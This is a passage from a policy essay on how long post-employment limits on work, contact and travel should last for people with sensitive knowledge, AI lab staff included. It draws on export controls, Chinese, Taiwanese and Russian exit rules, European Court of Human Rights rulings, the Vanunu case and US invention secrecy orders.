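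Australia's system falls between a ban and a reporting requirement, because it forbids the work by default but reviews each job. This is probably best for the few people with long-lasting secrets. For a large group who know little, it would create a queue of applications that are nearly always approved.

### What binds laboratory staff who hold no clearance

Neither the ban on former intelligence staff nor Directive 3 covers an engineer at a private US developer who has never held a clearance. She is still bound by her contract and by export controls, which apply to the technology and have no fixed term.

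Under the US deemed-export rule, someone with sensitive AI knowledge may need a licence to discuss controlled technology with a foreign colleague in California. The rule does not treat permanent residents or recognised refugees as foreign persons. A wilful breach can bring up to 20 years in prison.

The rule restricts less than this suggests, because many training methods are not on a control list and need no licence for most destinations. Published information is outside the rules, so an engineer's duty ends when somebody lawfully publishes the method. This is in effect an event-based term, which is fairer than a fixed number of years.

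Some US export rules restrict a person's work directly. Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain plants in China, and some Americans gave up jobs there as a result. This limit depends on the person's citizenship or residency and on what the plant makes. It applies even to people who have never had access to a secret, so measuring its length from the date of last access would make no sense.

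In June 2026 export controls briefly cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from two leading models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to export the models anywhere, or to release them to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, according to Just Security, so it suspended access worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but it could send a similar letter about another company's model.

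The letter restricted access to the models but did not limit where anyone could work after leaving. It mattered to staff because officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether. A ban would have affected a large share of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

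A proposal in Just Security would instead vet employees according to their access. Most would face only checks of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The strictest checks would apply to the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. The proposal borrows from US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from access.

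California law complicates these checks because an employer that hires an outside investigator must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. A counterintelligence service is unlikely to welcome these requirements. The contributors suggest that the federal government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. Some staff would still need individual licences, and Chinese nationals would find them hardest to get.

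The proposal covers only people who are gaining access or already have it. No US bill or rule since the June letter appears to set a waiting period before former laboratory staff can work for a foreign government or company. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, which has not become law, would go further in one respect by barring Americans from AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations. It too would apply regardless of what a person knows, and would have no end date linked to their knowledge.

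### The former Los Alamos scientists

The most quoted evidence for limits on foreign employment comes from *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by Strider, a US commercial intelligence company. Strider used public records to identify at least 162 people who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. It linked some of them to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

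Only 15 of the 162 had been permanent staff. Thirteen of those 15 had joined Chinese government talent programmes, which offer money and laboratories to scientists who come from abroad. At least one had held a Q clearance, which gives access to nuclear weapons secrets.

The other 147 had mostly been postdoctoral researchers and visitors, and much of the research at Los Alamos is unclassified. Many of them may have taken home only scientific training that the United States had offered them openly. Strider also had no comparison group. The total averages fewer than five people a year, and we can't tell whether that is a large share without knowing how many Chinese scientists passed through the laboratory and stayed in the West. Strider sells protection against this kind of recruitment, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. But public records miss anyone who works in secret,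 as the former ASML engineers in Shenzhen did under false names.

The count shows that China recruited successfully from a sensitive laboratory over several decades. It is little help in deciding how long a restriction should last, because it does not establish what each person knew or whether that knowledge was still secret when they used it. A two-year wait would have made a scientist's memory of one unpublished result much less useful, but it would have done very little to reduce the value of twenty years of experience.

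A US ban would also have been hard to enforce against most of the group. Once a Chinese citizen has moved back to China, an American court can punish him only if he travels somewhere that will hand him over. The threat of prison most deters people who want to keep living in the United States, who are also the least likely to leave for a Chinese weapons programme.

### Warning the authorities about danger

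A limit on foreign contact can stop someone from warning the authorities about a dangerous model. Suppose Holt learns that her old employer hid the results of its biological evaluation (item 10) from regulators. Her confidentiality duty covers the results and has no end date, and the people she most needs to tell may include officials in other countries where the company sells the model.

US law already provides most of what is needed for domestic reports. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to some damages from the employee. Since January 2026, California has also forbidden large AI developers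 to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. This protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so a pre-training engineer like Holt might not qualify.

The federal immunity covers only reports of suspected breaches of law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. It also covers only disclosures to American officials. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced models sold in the EU, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, but the US immunity would not protect someone who used that channel to disclose a trade secret. The immunity also would not replace an export licence if the report contained export-controlled technology.

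A post-access restriction should therefore include its own exemption. This could state that the restriction does not prevent a person from confidentially telling a lawyer, a regulator, the police or a legislative committee about a suspected breach of law or a serious danger to the public. The exemption should name the foreign regulators that supervise the developer, protect both current and former staff, and let them report without asking the employer first.

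An exemption this wide could tempt someone to pass secrets to a foreign state and call it a safety report. Limiting it to named bodies and to the information needed for the report reduces that risk. Holt could tell the AI Office that the company had concealed a dangerous result and leave out how the evaluators obtained it and how the company trained the model. If the office needed controlled technical details, it could request them through the US government. Classified information would still have to go to an inspector general or an intelligence committee in Congress, because a company cannot waive a duty the government imposed.

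## Limits on travel abroad

No US rule makes former staff of private AI companies ask permission to travel, so they can fly to almost any country the day after they leave their jobs. Export controls do limit what they may explain there. China, Taiwan and Russia restrict travel by some people who have left secret work, usually for one to ten years. China also restricts travel by AI staff at private companies, under orders it has not published.

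A travel limit burdens people more than a ban on working for foreign governments, because it also affects holidays, conferences and visits to relatives. But border officers can enforce it before the person leaves, while courts can do much less afterwards. ASML's $845 million judgment, for example, did not stop a former engineer from working in Beijing.

### China's declassification period

China's law on state secrets has the clearest rule about people who have left secret work. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows the older text alongside the version in force since May 2024. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation updated in March 2026, lists no later revision.

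The law divides people whose posts involve state secrets into three grades: core, important and general. These people need approval to go abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. When people leave such a post, they enter a declassification period, during which they may not take a job or go abroad in breach of state rules. The rule for this period covered only employment until the 2024 revision added travel. After the period ends, they must still keep the secrets.

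Neither the law nor its implementing regulation, the State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), gives a length in years for any grade. The ranges that Chinese employers usually quote come from official guidance, and some institutions set their own. Nanchang Hangkong University's internal rules, *涉密人员保密管理规定* (2018), show how the three grades of staff match the three levels of secret.

| Grade of person | Level of secret | Declassification period usually quoted | Normal maximum life of the secret |
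|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Top secret | 3 to 5 years | 30 years |
| Important | Highly secret | 2 to 3 years | 20 years |
| General | Secret | 1 to 2 years | 10 years |

The guidance also allows longer periods, even lifelong ones, for a few people who know an exceptional amount. The statute does not include the ranges, so anyone who needs to know her own period should rely on her employer's written decision.

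The employing body sets the length of the declassification period before the person leaves. It must also collect her documents and equipment and cancel her access to classified systems, so the period should begin close to her last-access date. At Nanchang Hangkong, people in the declassification period stay under the controls for their old grade, so a former holder of an important post would presumably still have to ask permission before each trip.

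In 2018 a rocket engineer named Zhang left a state research institute in Xi'an for a private company, and his pay rose from 120,000 yuan a year to about a million. The institute announced that he belonged to the important grade and had a two-year declassification period. Xie (2021) used the case in *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制* to argue that employers have a conflict of interest, because they set the period and can use it to keep staff they don't want to lose. He proposed that an outside panel with government authority settle disputes over the length of the period and the jobs it rules out. He also criticised the lack of compensation.

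The 2024 revision addressed the second complaint by promising benefits or compensation to people whose rights are harmed by secrecy. Neither the law nor the regulation sets an amount, and employers still choose how long the restrictions last.

Two years is also an odd length for restricting someone with a rocket engineer's knowledge. If that knowledge has a half-life of ten years, a restriction is worthwhile under the formula used for Holt only when the expected loss exceeds about 173 months of the restriction's cost. If the loss is 500 months of cost, the best length is about 15 years. Two years is best only if the loss is close to 199 months of cost. The Chinese ranges are probably an administrative compromise that reduces the danger somewhat and relies on the confidentiality duty to address what remains.

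For most AI methods, the ranges look too long. If a method has a half-life of four months, the chance that it is still useful to a rival after three years is about one in 500.

At Chinese AI companies, the state secrets law covers only engineers whose posts involve state secrets, for example on a military contract. But the law's list of possible state secrets includes science and technology, so the government could classify a commercial training method and bring the people who know it under these rules.

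### Travel approval for staff at private AI companies

Outsiders know about wider limits on Chinese AI staff only from journalists' unnamed sources. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but had not forbidden it. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information. They also feared that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as many in China believe it did with Meng Wanzhou of Huawei, whom Canada arrested at the United States' request in 2018. The risk of arrest doesn't depend on how old a person's knowledge is, so the half-life of that knowledge can't determine when the advice should end.

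The approval requirement reported in May 2026 went further. According to The Straits Times, some engineers at private firms already reported their trips abroad but had not always needed permission. Agencies were now telling selected founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before leaving. Officials chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. It was unclear how many people this affected.

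By late September, agencies had begun telling some prominent founders and company heads that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The government planned to add more people over time, according to a Bloomberg report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule would apply to the families of everyone on the list. The industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment on either report.

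Neither report mentions what happens when someone on the list resigns or retires. Officials reportedly list people individually, so leaving the company may not remove them from the list, but the requirement may also end with the job. It therefore sets no precedent for any particular length of restriction, and it may not apply after a person's access ends.

These reported orders have no published criteria, time limit or means of appeal. Unlike people under the declassification period, who have a grade and an end date, people on the AI list can plan only by asking the officials who put them there.

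### State Council Order No. 841

The order that took effect on 15 September 2026 is published law, and it works differently from the approval requirement. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the order's opening articles in Chinese with an English translation. Article 4 lists three grounds on which the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

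| Ground in Article 4 | Who decides | Length | Count starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years | When the penalty is complete |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | 6 months to 3 years | On return to China |
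| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None stated | None stated |

The technology ground has no minimum or maximum length and no starting date. In the Chinese text, the sentence on this ground ends with the power to refuse exit, while the two sentences before it each give a range of six months to three years. The drafters evidently knew how to set a limit, so it would be unsafe to assume that the three-year maximum also applies here. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) also conclude that the provision sets no uniform fixed term.

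Commentators disagree about how broadly the technology ground applies. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 in its note *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who may threaten national security, even if they broke no particular rule. Song and Guan say that the technology ground requires a violation, and that occupation or employer alone cannot justify taking away someone's right to leave. The wording supports Song and Guan, because the sentence begins with a citizen who violates the rules.

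The difference may matter less in practice than it seems. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving China if they may endanger national security or interests. In March 2026, six months before the new order took effect, the authorities were examining the sale of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, to the US company Meta. They stopped the head of Manus from leaving China during the review, and the Financial Times reported that they had barred two Manus co-founders. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase.

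Order No. 841 responds to alleged misconduct, so it does not create a waiting period for everyone who leaves an AI company. It also doesn't require the length of a ban to depend on what the person knows. An engineer might be stopped years after her last access for sending a controlled file abroad, while a colleague who left yesterday with more recent secrets could travel freely under this order.

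Even so, the order may affect people who change jobs. Song and Guan warn that a conversation, or remote access to a computer system, could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They advise companies to review the position of any employee who plans to leave for a competitor abroad. Cautious employers may discourage all such moves, and a rule against violations would then work much like a restriction on everyone.

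The authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons and how to challenge the decision. It can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases could easily fall within that exception, so the person might first learn of the ban at the airport.

### Taiwan and Russia

Taiwan's main travel rule for technology specialists applies only to trips to mainland China. Since 2022, people who work on designated "national core key technologies" with more than a set amount of government support have needed official approval to go there. The requirement continues for three years after they leave that work or the support ends. Anyone who travels without the required approval can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The rule does not cover engineers whose research had no government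 support, even if they know more than colleagues who are covered.

Restricting travel to one destination burdens most people much less than restricting all travel abroad. An engineer from Taipei who faces limits on visiting mainland China can still go to conferences in Europe or take a holiday in Japan. But a recruiter from the mainland can meet her in Japan just as easily.

Former defence staff in Taiwan face a broader limit. A Ministry of National Defense rule (2023) requires those who held classified information to get permission to leave Taiwan during the first three years after their service ends. The ministry's units can normally extend this period once, by up to three more years, depending on the person's work and the secrets involved. Separate rules cover trips to mainland China.

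Russia's law on leaving the country allows travel limits of up to five years for people who had access to its two highest levels of state secret and accepted the limit in their contracts. A commission can extend the limit to no more than ten years in total if the information is still classified at that level. The limit runs from when the person last saw the information, so it depends more on the last-access date than Taiwan's limits do. If someone last handled secrets in 2020 and retired in 2026, a five-year limit under the Russian law would have ended before retirement, while the three-year limit for Taiwan's defence ministry staff would start at retirement.

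The Russian commission has to decide whether the information is still classified, though, which is the wrong test because information can stay classified after a rival has learned it. Russia has also tightened its exit controls since 2022. For example, since December 2023 people under a travel ban have had to hand in their passports within days of receiving notice. The five- and ten-year periods may have changed too, so it is worth checking them against the current text of the law.

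| Rule | Trips covered | Length after leaving | Count starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, declassification period | All foreign travel | Usually 1 to 5 years, by grade | On leaving the secret post |
| China, listed AI staff (anonymous reports) | All foreign travel | Unknown | Unknown |
| Taiwan, core technology | Mainland China | 3 years | When the work or support ends |
| Taiwan, former defence staff | Foreign travel, with separate rules for the mainland | 3 years, normally extendable once by up to 3 | When service ends |
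| Russia | All foreign travel | Up to 5 years, extendable to 10 in total | On last seeing the information |

### The Soviet refusals

The Soviet Union shows what can happen when a travel limit has no required end. From the late 1960s, large numbers of Soviet Jews applied to emigrate, mostly to Israel. Officials refused many of them because they had once had access to state secrets. Applicants often lost their jobs as soon as they applied, and officials kept describing their knowledge as sensitive even as they spent years outside their professions.

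Vladimir Slepak, a radio engineer, applied to leave the Soviet Union in 1970 and received permission in October 1987. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in automatic control, applied in 1971 and left in 1988. Electronics changed almost completely in that time. If the chance that Slepak's knowledge was still useful halved every three years, which is slow for electronics, it was about one in fifty after 17 years.

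The number of people allowed to leave also followed politics more closely than technology. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, when it still hoped for better relations with the United States. Fewer than 1,000 left in 1984, when relations were very poor. The length of time that Soviet secrets stayed sensitive had not changed enough in those five years to explain the drop. The state often used secrecy as a pretext for refusing people it did not want to lose, or whose departure embarrassed it.

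Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1985 that people who knew state secrets would have to wait five or, at most, ten years to leave the country. Many had already waited longer. A Soviet law of 1991 set a normal limit of five years, and Russia kept that figure in its own law. A fixed maximum gives the person a date after which officials can't keep her in the country without openly breaking the law. It has not prevented every abuse, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia over such bans.

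Soviet officials also refused people permission to leave because a parent or spouse had known secrets. China reportedly requires the families of AI executives to get approval before traveling abroad, which is much milder than forbidding travel. But it has a similar effect on the executive, who is more likely to come home if her children cannot leave. If a relative has no sensitive knowledge, what they know can't justify the restriction or determine how long it should last.

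### What a travel ban adds when people can talk online

A travel ban would not stop Holt from explaining the change to the training rule, item 3 on her list, in a ten-minute video call. She could share the data proportions and the result of the failed architecture test the same way. A time limit makes most sense for short, specific secrets like these.

A former AI engineer could also work for a foreign rival for months without leaving home. In June 2025, the US Justice Department said that North Korean programmers had used false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Some also stole sensitive information from their employers, including export-controlled military technology.

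Defenders of travel limits can reply that tacit knowledge is much harder to pass on from a distance. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s. He found that no laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built the laser. Western physicists later failed for about twenty years to reproduce Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. A group in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after members of the Glasgow and Russian teams had worked in each other's laboratories.

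The ASML veterans in Shenzhen worked on a prototype that filled much of a factory floor, and they probably could not have done that by video.

AI engineers mostly work on screens even when they sit in the same room. An experienced engineer could watch the error curve of a training run from another continent and warn that it was about to fail. Her advice would probably be worse than if she worked beside the team every day. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined about 20 million research papers and 4 million patents, and found that teams spread over several places were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place. But those teams still produced a great deal of useful work, and a rival trying to catch up does not need a breakthrough.

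Remote work also carries risks for the rival, which has to give an outsider access to its computing cluster or send her its results. Both leave records that a security service might find. A recruit who moves abroad is much harder for her home country to watch, so a secret project that wants her help for years probably benefits a good deal from having her there in person.

The best length for a travel ban depends heavily on how many leaks could happen without travel. Suppose an engineer's secret has a half-life of four months, and her qV/c would be 50 months if a ban could stop every leak. The formula then gives a best length of 12.5 months. If nine in ten of those leaks could happen by phone or message anyway, the best length falls to zero.

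A travel ban therefore hardly protects training methods. It protects general skill most, such as the ability to run very large training jobs, which may take months of working together to pass on. Such skill doesn't expire at any natural point, so a government that bans travel to protect it is in effect restricting emigration.

People pass on little tacit knowledge during short trips. A week at a conference is long enough for a careless conversation or an approach by a recruiter, but not for teaching a team how to train a model. A ban on certain foreign jobs targets the months of cooperation that matter most and leaves people free to visit their relatives. The travel ban's remaining advantage is that it is easier to enforce. That is a fairly good reason to stop someone from leaving when there is evidence that she is about to take a prohibited job, but a much weaker reason to make thousands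 of people ask permission for holidays.

### Whether travel limits drive people away

Bloomberg warned, in reports carried by The Straits Times and Business Standard, that the Chinese approval requirement may force ambitious engineers to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Officials restrict people once they become important, so an engineer who wants to be able to leave has a reason to go before then. An engineer already abroad has a reason not to return, since she might not be able to leave again. The extension to families strengthens both reasons.

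The reports gave no figures to support this. By September the requirement had been public for only four months, too short a time to see its effect on careers.

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, looked at 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. Most had evidently decided to stay before China began to require approval for travel abroad, so the requirement can't explain their choice, but it may make them harder to attract back.

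Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China. Such researchers may care less about losing easy travel than colleagues who have studied or worked abroad. But they may have wanted to go later, once they were well known.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative suggests that measures meant to protect knowledge can drive away the people who have it. This campaign against economic espionage ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to the prosecution of several academics of Chinese descent. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 per cent after it began. The pandemic and better job offers in China probably account for part of that rise. The campaign also threatened people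 with prison, which is more frightening than having to apply for permission to travel.

East Germany's experience in 1961 supports the idea that people leave early when they expect to lose the chance. About 30,000 people left that July, many because they feared that the government would soon shut the last open crossing in Berlin, which it did on 13 August. However, few Chinese engineers want to leave as badly as those East Germans did.

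The East German case also shows that a closed border can keep most people in, as does the Soviet one. The economists Borjas and Doran (2012) found that more than 1,000 mathematicians, nearly a tenth of the Soviet total, emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed. Presumably many would have left sooner if they could. A government that cares only about keeping its current experts may therefore judge that travel limits work, and accept that it will attract fewer new ones.

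Early emigration harms China without revealing many secrets. A student who leaves at 22 takes her talent but knows nothing about unpublished training methods. If ten such students stay abroad for every senior engineer the travel limit keeps home, China may protect its current methods and still have fewer good ideas in ten years. Existing evidence does not show whether the ratio is closer to ten students per engineer or one student per ten engineers.

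The effect of China's travel limits will be difficult to measure even with several years of data. The United States has made it harder for Chinese engineers to move there, and since September 2025 many employers have had to pay $100,000 for a new H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers. Fewer departures from China might therefore reflect American policy as much as Chinese policy. Researchers could compare Chinese AI specialists with Chinese scientists in fields that face no new travel limits, since both groups are subject to the same US visa rules. However, American officials may apply those rules more strictly to AI specialists.

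A known end date would probably reduce the incentive to leave early. An engineer who expects to need permission to travel for one year after her last access can plan around it, much as she would around garden leave. If officials can add her to a list at any time and never have to remove her, her safest plan is to leave before they notice her.

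## Reviewing and ending a restriction

A restriction that was reasonable on the last-access date can become unjustified a few months later if someone publishes the secret or finds a better method. Under human rights law on leaving one's country, a limit must therefore be necessary when it is imposed and remain necessary for as long as it lasts. Those rules apply to states and mainly concern travel, but the same test suits limits on employment and contact.

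### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may limit that right only by law, and only where necessary for national security or a few other purposes.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). A restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, must be the least intrusive way of doing so, and must be proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must use precise criteria, and officials must give reasons. A state fails these tests if it stops people from leaving "merely" because they hold state secrets. That word leaves room for a restriction based on something more, such as evidence that a particular person intends to disclose a particular secret. The committee adds that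 states must protect the right to leave from private interference, so an employer could not avoid these tests by writing a travel ban into a contract.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of Cold War rivals, agreed more detailed rules in Vienna in January 1989. Under CSCE (1989), a state must tell people before they take up secret work how that work could affect later requests to travel. If the state refuses a request on security grounds, the restriction must have a strict time limit and be as short as possible. The person can have the refusal reviewed within six months and at regular intervals after that. Each review must consider changes such as the time since the person last did secret work.

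The text sets no maximum length for a restriction, but it requires a decision within three working days when someone asks to visit a dying relative or attend a family funeral. It also says that refusing one person must not affect anyone else's application, which would rule out restricting the families of AI executives. China never accepted these rules.

| Standard | Who has accepted it | Notable absences |
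|---|---|---|
| Article 12 of the Covenant | More than 170 states, including the US, the UK, Israel, Russia and South Korea | China, which signed in 1998 but has not ratified |
| 1989 Vienna document | The US, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe | China, Israel, South Korea |
| Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights | Most members of the Council of Europe; Russia until September 2022 | The UK, which signed but has not ratified |

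The 35 states named in the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting* (1989) made a political promise, which no court can enforce. The Covenant is a binding treaty, but Americans cannot rely on it directly in US courts. Taiwan is not a UN member but wrote the Covenant into its own law in 2009. Only Protocol No. 4, which also protects the right to leave, comes with an international court whose judgments bind the losing state.

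### Three rulings against Russia

In 1977, Arkadiy Bartik began working for a state corporation that developed rockets and spacecraft. He handed in his secret notebooks on 14 August 1996 and resigned six days later. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, but the authorities refused to give Bartik a passport for foreign travel until 2001.

In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found no link between Bartik's travel ban and its purpose of protecting secrets. The Soviet state had also controlled letters and contact with foreigners, so a travel ban helped block every way for secrets to get out. After those controls ended, Bartik could have revealed what he knew without leaving the country. Russian officials and judges had considered whether the information was still sensitive, but not whether the ban still protected it or whether a milder restriction would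 be enough.

Russia banned Sergey Soltysyak, an officer at the Baikonur launch site, from travelling abroad because he had known the settings and results of rocket tests. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the government argued that he had accepted the restriction in his contract in return for a 20 per cent pay rise, and that foreign agents might abduct him abroad. The court called the abduction risk conjecture. Because Russia was by then the only Council of Europe member with such a ban, the court required a particularly compelling justification, and it found none. The authorities had also told Soltysyak that the ban would last until August 2009, although the legal maximum of five years ended in December 2008.

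*Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018) concerned ten people, several of whom had travelled abroad with official approval while they still had access to secrets. Gennadiy Berkovich's employer had sent him to France, China and Greece. Another applicant, Igor Boldyrev, had visited his parents in Estonia more than ten times during his military service. After he left the army, a Moscow court refused to let him visit his sick mother and said her health was "of no legal significance". She died in November 2009, more than two years before his ban ended.

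| Person | What they had known | Last access | Ban ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik | Rocket and spacecraft development | August 1996 | August 2001 |
| Soltysyak | Rocket test launches | December 2003 | August 2009 |
| Berkovich | Air defence weapons | February 2004 | February 2009 |
| Ilchenko | Work of the army's general headquarters | February 2009 | February 2014 |
| Yenin | Details of security service informants | July 2010 | July 2015 |
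| Burnayev | An investigation into a theft | Not given | May 2016 |

The other six people in the 2018 case had served in the army or the security service, and their bans lasted about three to five years after they left. The judgment does not describe their secrets.

The court ruled that a limit must be justified "from the outset and throughout its duration". It also did not accept that the employees had freely consented by signing, because they had no influence over the standard contract. Their pay rise had been for handling secrets, and it stopped when they left. An AI company that asks new staff to sign a restriction in return for higher pay should expect the same criticism.

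These rulings do not establish how long a ban may last. In Bartik's case the court counted the five years against Russia, and noted that he had been unable to travel for 24 years in all. But its main objection was that the ban could not stop the secret from getting out, and neither could a one-year ban. A ban on particular foreign jobs might avoid this objection.

### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu is a harder case because the state had evidence about him personally. He became a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona in 1976 and resigned in late 1985. The next year he gave the Sunday Times photographs of the site and an account of its work. Israeli agents abducted him, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

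Mordechai Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004, more than 18 years after he last had access to nuclear secrets. Two days earlier, officials had issued two orders, which the Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004) describes. The interior minister barred him from leaving Israel for twelve months. An army order required him, for six months, to tell the police before he moved house or spent a night elsewhere. Without permission, he could not enter a foreign embassy, go within 500 metres of an airport or border crossing, or communicate with any foreigner.

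The state argued that he still remembered secrets the newspaper had not published and meant to reveal them. It relied heavily on letters he wrote from his cell, including one from 1998 in which he promised to publish everything he knew once he was free. His lawyers replied that he had told the newspaper everything in 1986, and produced a supporting statement from Frank Barnaby, the expert who had questioned him for the newspaper. They also argued that the real aim was to keep punishing him. The judges accepted the state's assessment and rejected his petition.

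The first orders against Vanunu are easier to defend than the Russian bans, since he had disclosed secrets before and had said he would do it again. Even so, the orders didn't keep him from a foreign audience. The BBC broadcast an interview that an Israeli intermediary had recorded with him within weeks of his release, according to Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*.

Amnesty International reported that officials renewed the restrictions for another year when they first expired. According to Amnesty International (2010), the army had been renewing its order every six months, which would make twelve renewals by April 2010. JTA, a Jewish news agency, counted only seven extensions in an undated report on a later ruling, perhaps because it left out some of the six-month renewals. In May 2010, Vanunu was jailed again for unauthorised meetings with foreigners, including his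 Norwegian girlfriend, according to Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010).

Judges continued to side with the state. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* reports a ruling that Vanunu still had dangerous secrets and wanted to reveal them, though the judges urged the state to look for ways to ease his conditions. Bob, in *High Court*, reported that the judges wanted rigorous periodic reviews but thought the state had met its standard of proof. Nearly eleven years after his release, the state offered to let him have one short conversation with each foreigner. According to +972 Magazine's *High Court*, Vanunu refused because he would have had to time each conversation and then ignore the person forever.

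*40 years later* (Hall, 2026), written for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, reports that Mordechai Vanunu was still barred from leaving Israel or speaking to foreigners in September 2026, almost 41 years after he left Dimona. If his remaining secrets had a half-life of ten years, which is long for technical knowledge, the chance that they were still useful would have been about 28 per cent on his release from prison and 6 per cent by 2026. The state may instead worry that he could embarrass it as a witness, even with outdated technical knowledge, because Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

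Vanunu seems to have no way to end the restrictions. If he reveals nothing, officials can say that the restrictions are working, and if he says he has nothing left to reveal, they can choose not to believe him. The judges have seen secret evidence that he has not seen, so outsiders can't rule out that the state is right. But a restriction is no longer temporary if neither the person's behaviour nor the passage of time can end it.

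### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication might harm national security. In peacetime the order expires automatically after a year unless the agency that requested it decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. The order restricts what the inventor may publish but not where they may travel or work, and the owner of the application can claim compensation.

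In practice, agencies renew nearly all of these orders. More than 5,000 were in force at the end of each year in the 2010s, according to figures the patent office released to the Federation of American Scientists. The total kept rising even though the office issued only about a hundred new orders a year, so agencies must have lifted fewer than one in fifty each year. At a rate of one in fifty, half of the orders issued in any given year would still be in force 34 years later.

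Some of these inventions may well deserve decades of secrecy, since the government selects very few of the applications it sees. But the agency that benefits from secrecy also decides on renewal, and its officials have the same reason to be cautious as those who classify documents. An expiry date does little to limit secrecy unless someone outside the agency must agree to the renewal.

### A procedure for AI staff

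An employer or government could put these rules into practice as follows:

1. Before a person accepts sensitive work, tell them in writing which limits may follow, how long each could last and what they would be paid.
2. When their access ends, record the date and draw up an inventory of what they will remember.
3. Give each limit an end date, counted from the last-access date, and name the event that would end it sooner.
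4. Pay the person for as long as a limit keeps them out of work.
5. Have an independent reviewer examine the limits within six months, and again whenever someone publishes or supersedes an item.
6. End each limit on its date unless the body that imposed it gives the reviewer new evidence for renewing it.

The reviewer must be able to see the secret material, or the body that imposed the restriction will win every argument by saying that it cannot explain its reasons. In Bartik's case, a Russian court asked several design bureaus whether the information was still sensitive and got no reply, so it relied on a security manager from his old employer. For a private company, the reviewer could be a retired engineer chosen by both sides and bound by a confidentiality duty. A state needs a judge or tribunal. In some security cases, Britain and Canada also use special advocates, lawyers cleared to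 see secret evidence and challenge it on a person's behalf.

The person must also be a party to the review. In the Soltysyak case, the European Court of Human Rights gave little weight to Russia's commission on state secrets because Soltysyak could only petition it and wait for the result. By the time Berkovich wanted to appeal, the government had disbanded the commission. If no reviewer decides by the deadline, the restriction should lapse.

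Reviews could lead to a restriction being renewed indefinitely. The original calculation avoids this problem because it allows for the chance that a secret has already lost its value without anyone noticing. But suppose a reviewer could prove, when a 12.5-month limit ran out, that no rival had yet learned the secret. If the risk of a rival learning it is constant over time, the secret would be as likely to survive the next four months as it was to survive the first four, and the formula would give another 12.5 months. The same would happen at every later review with the same finding. Vanunu's restrictions have been renewed repeatedly in roughly this way.

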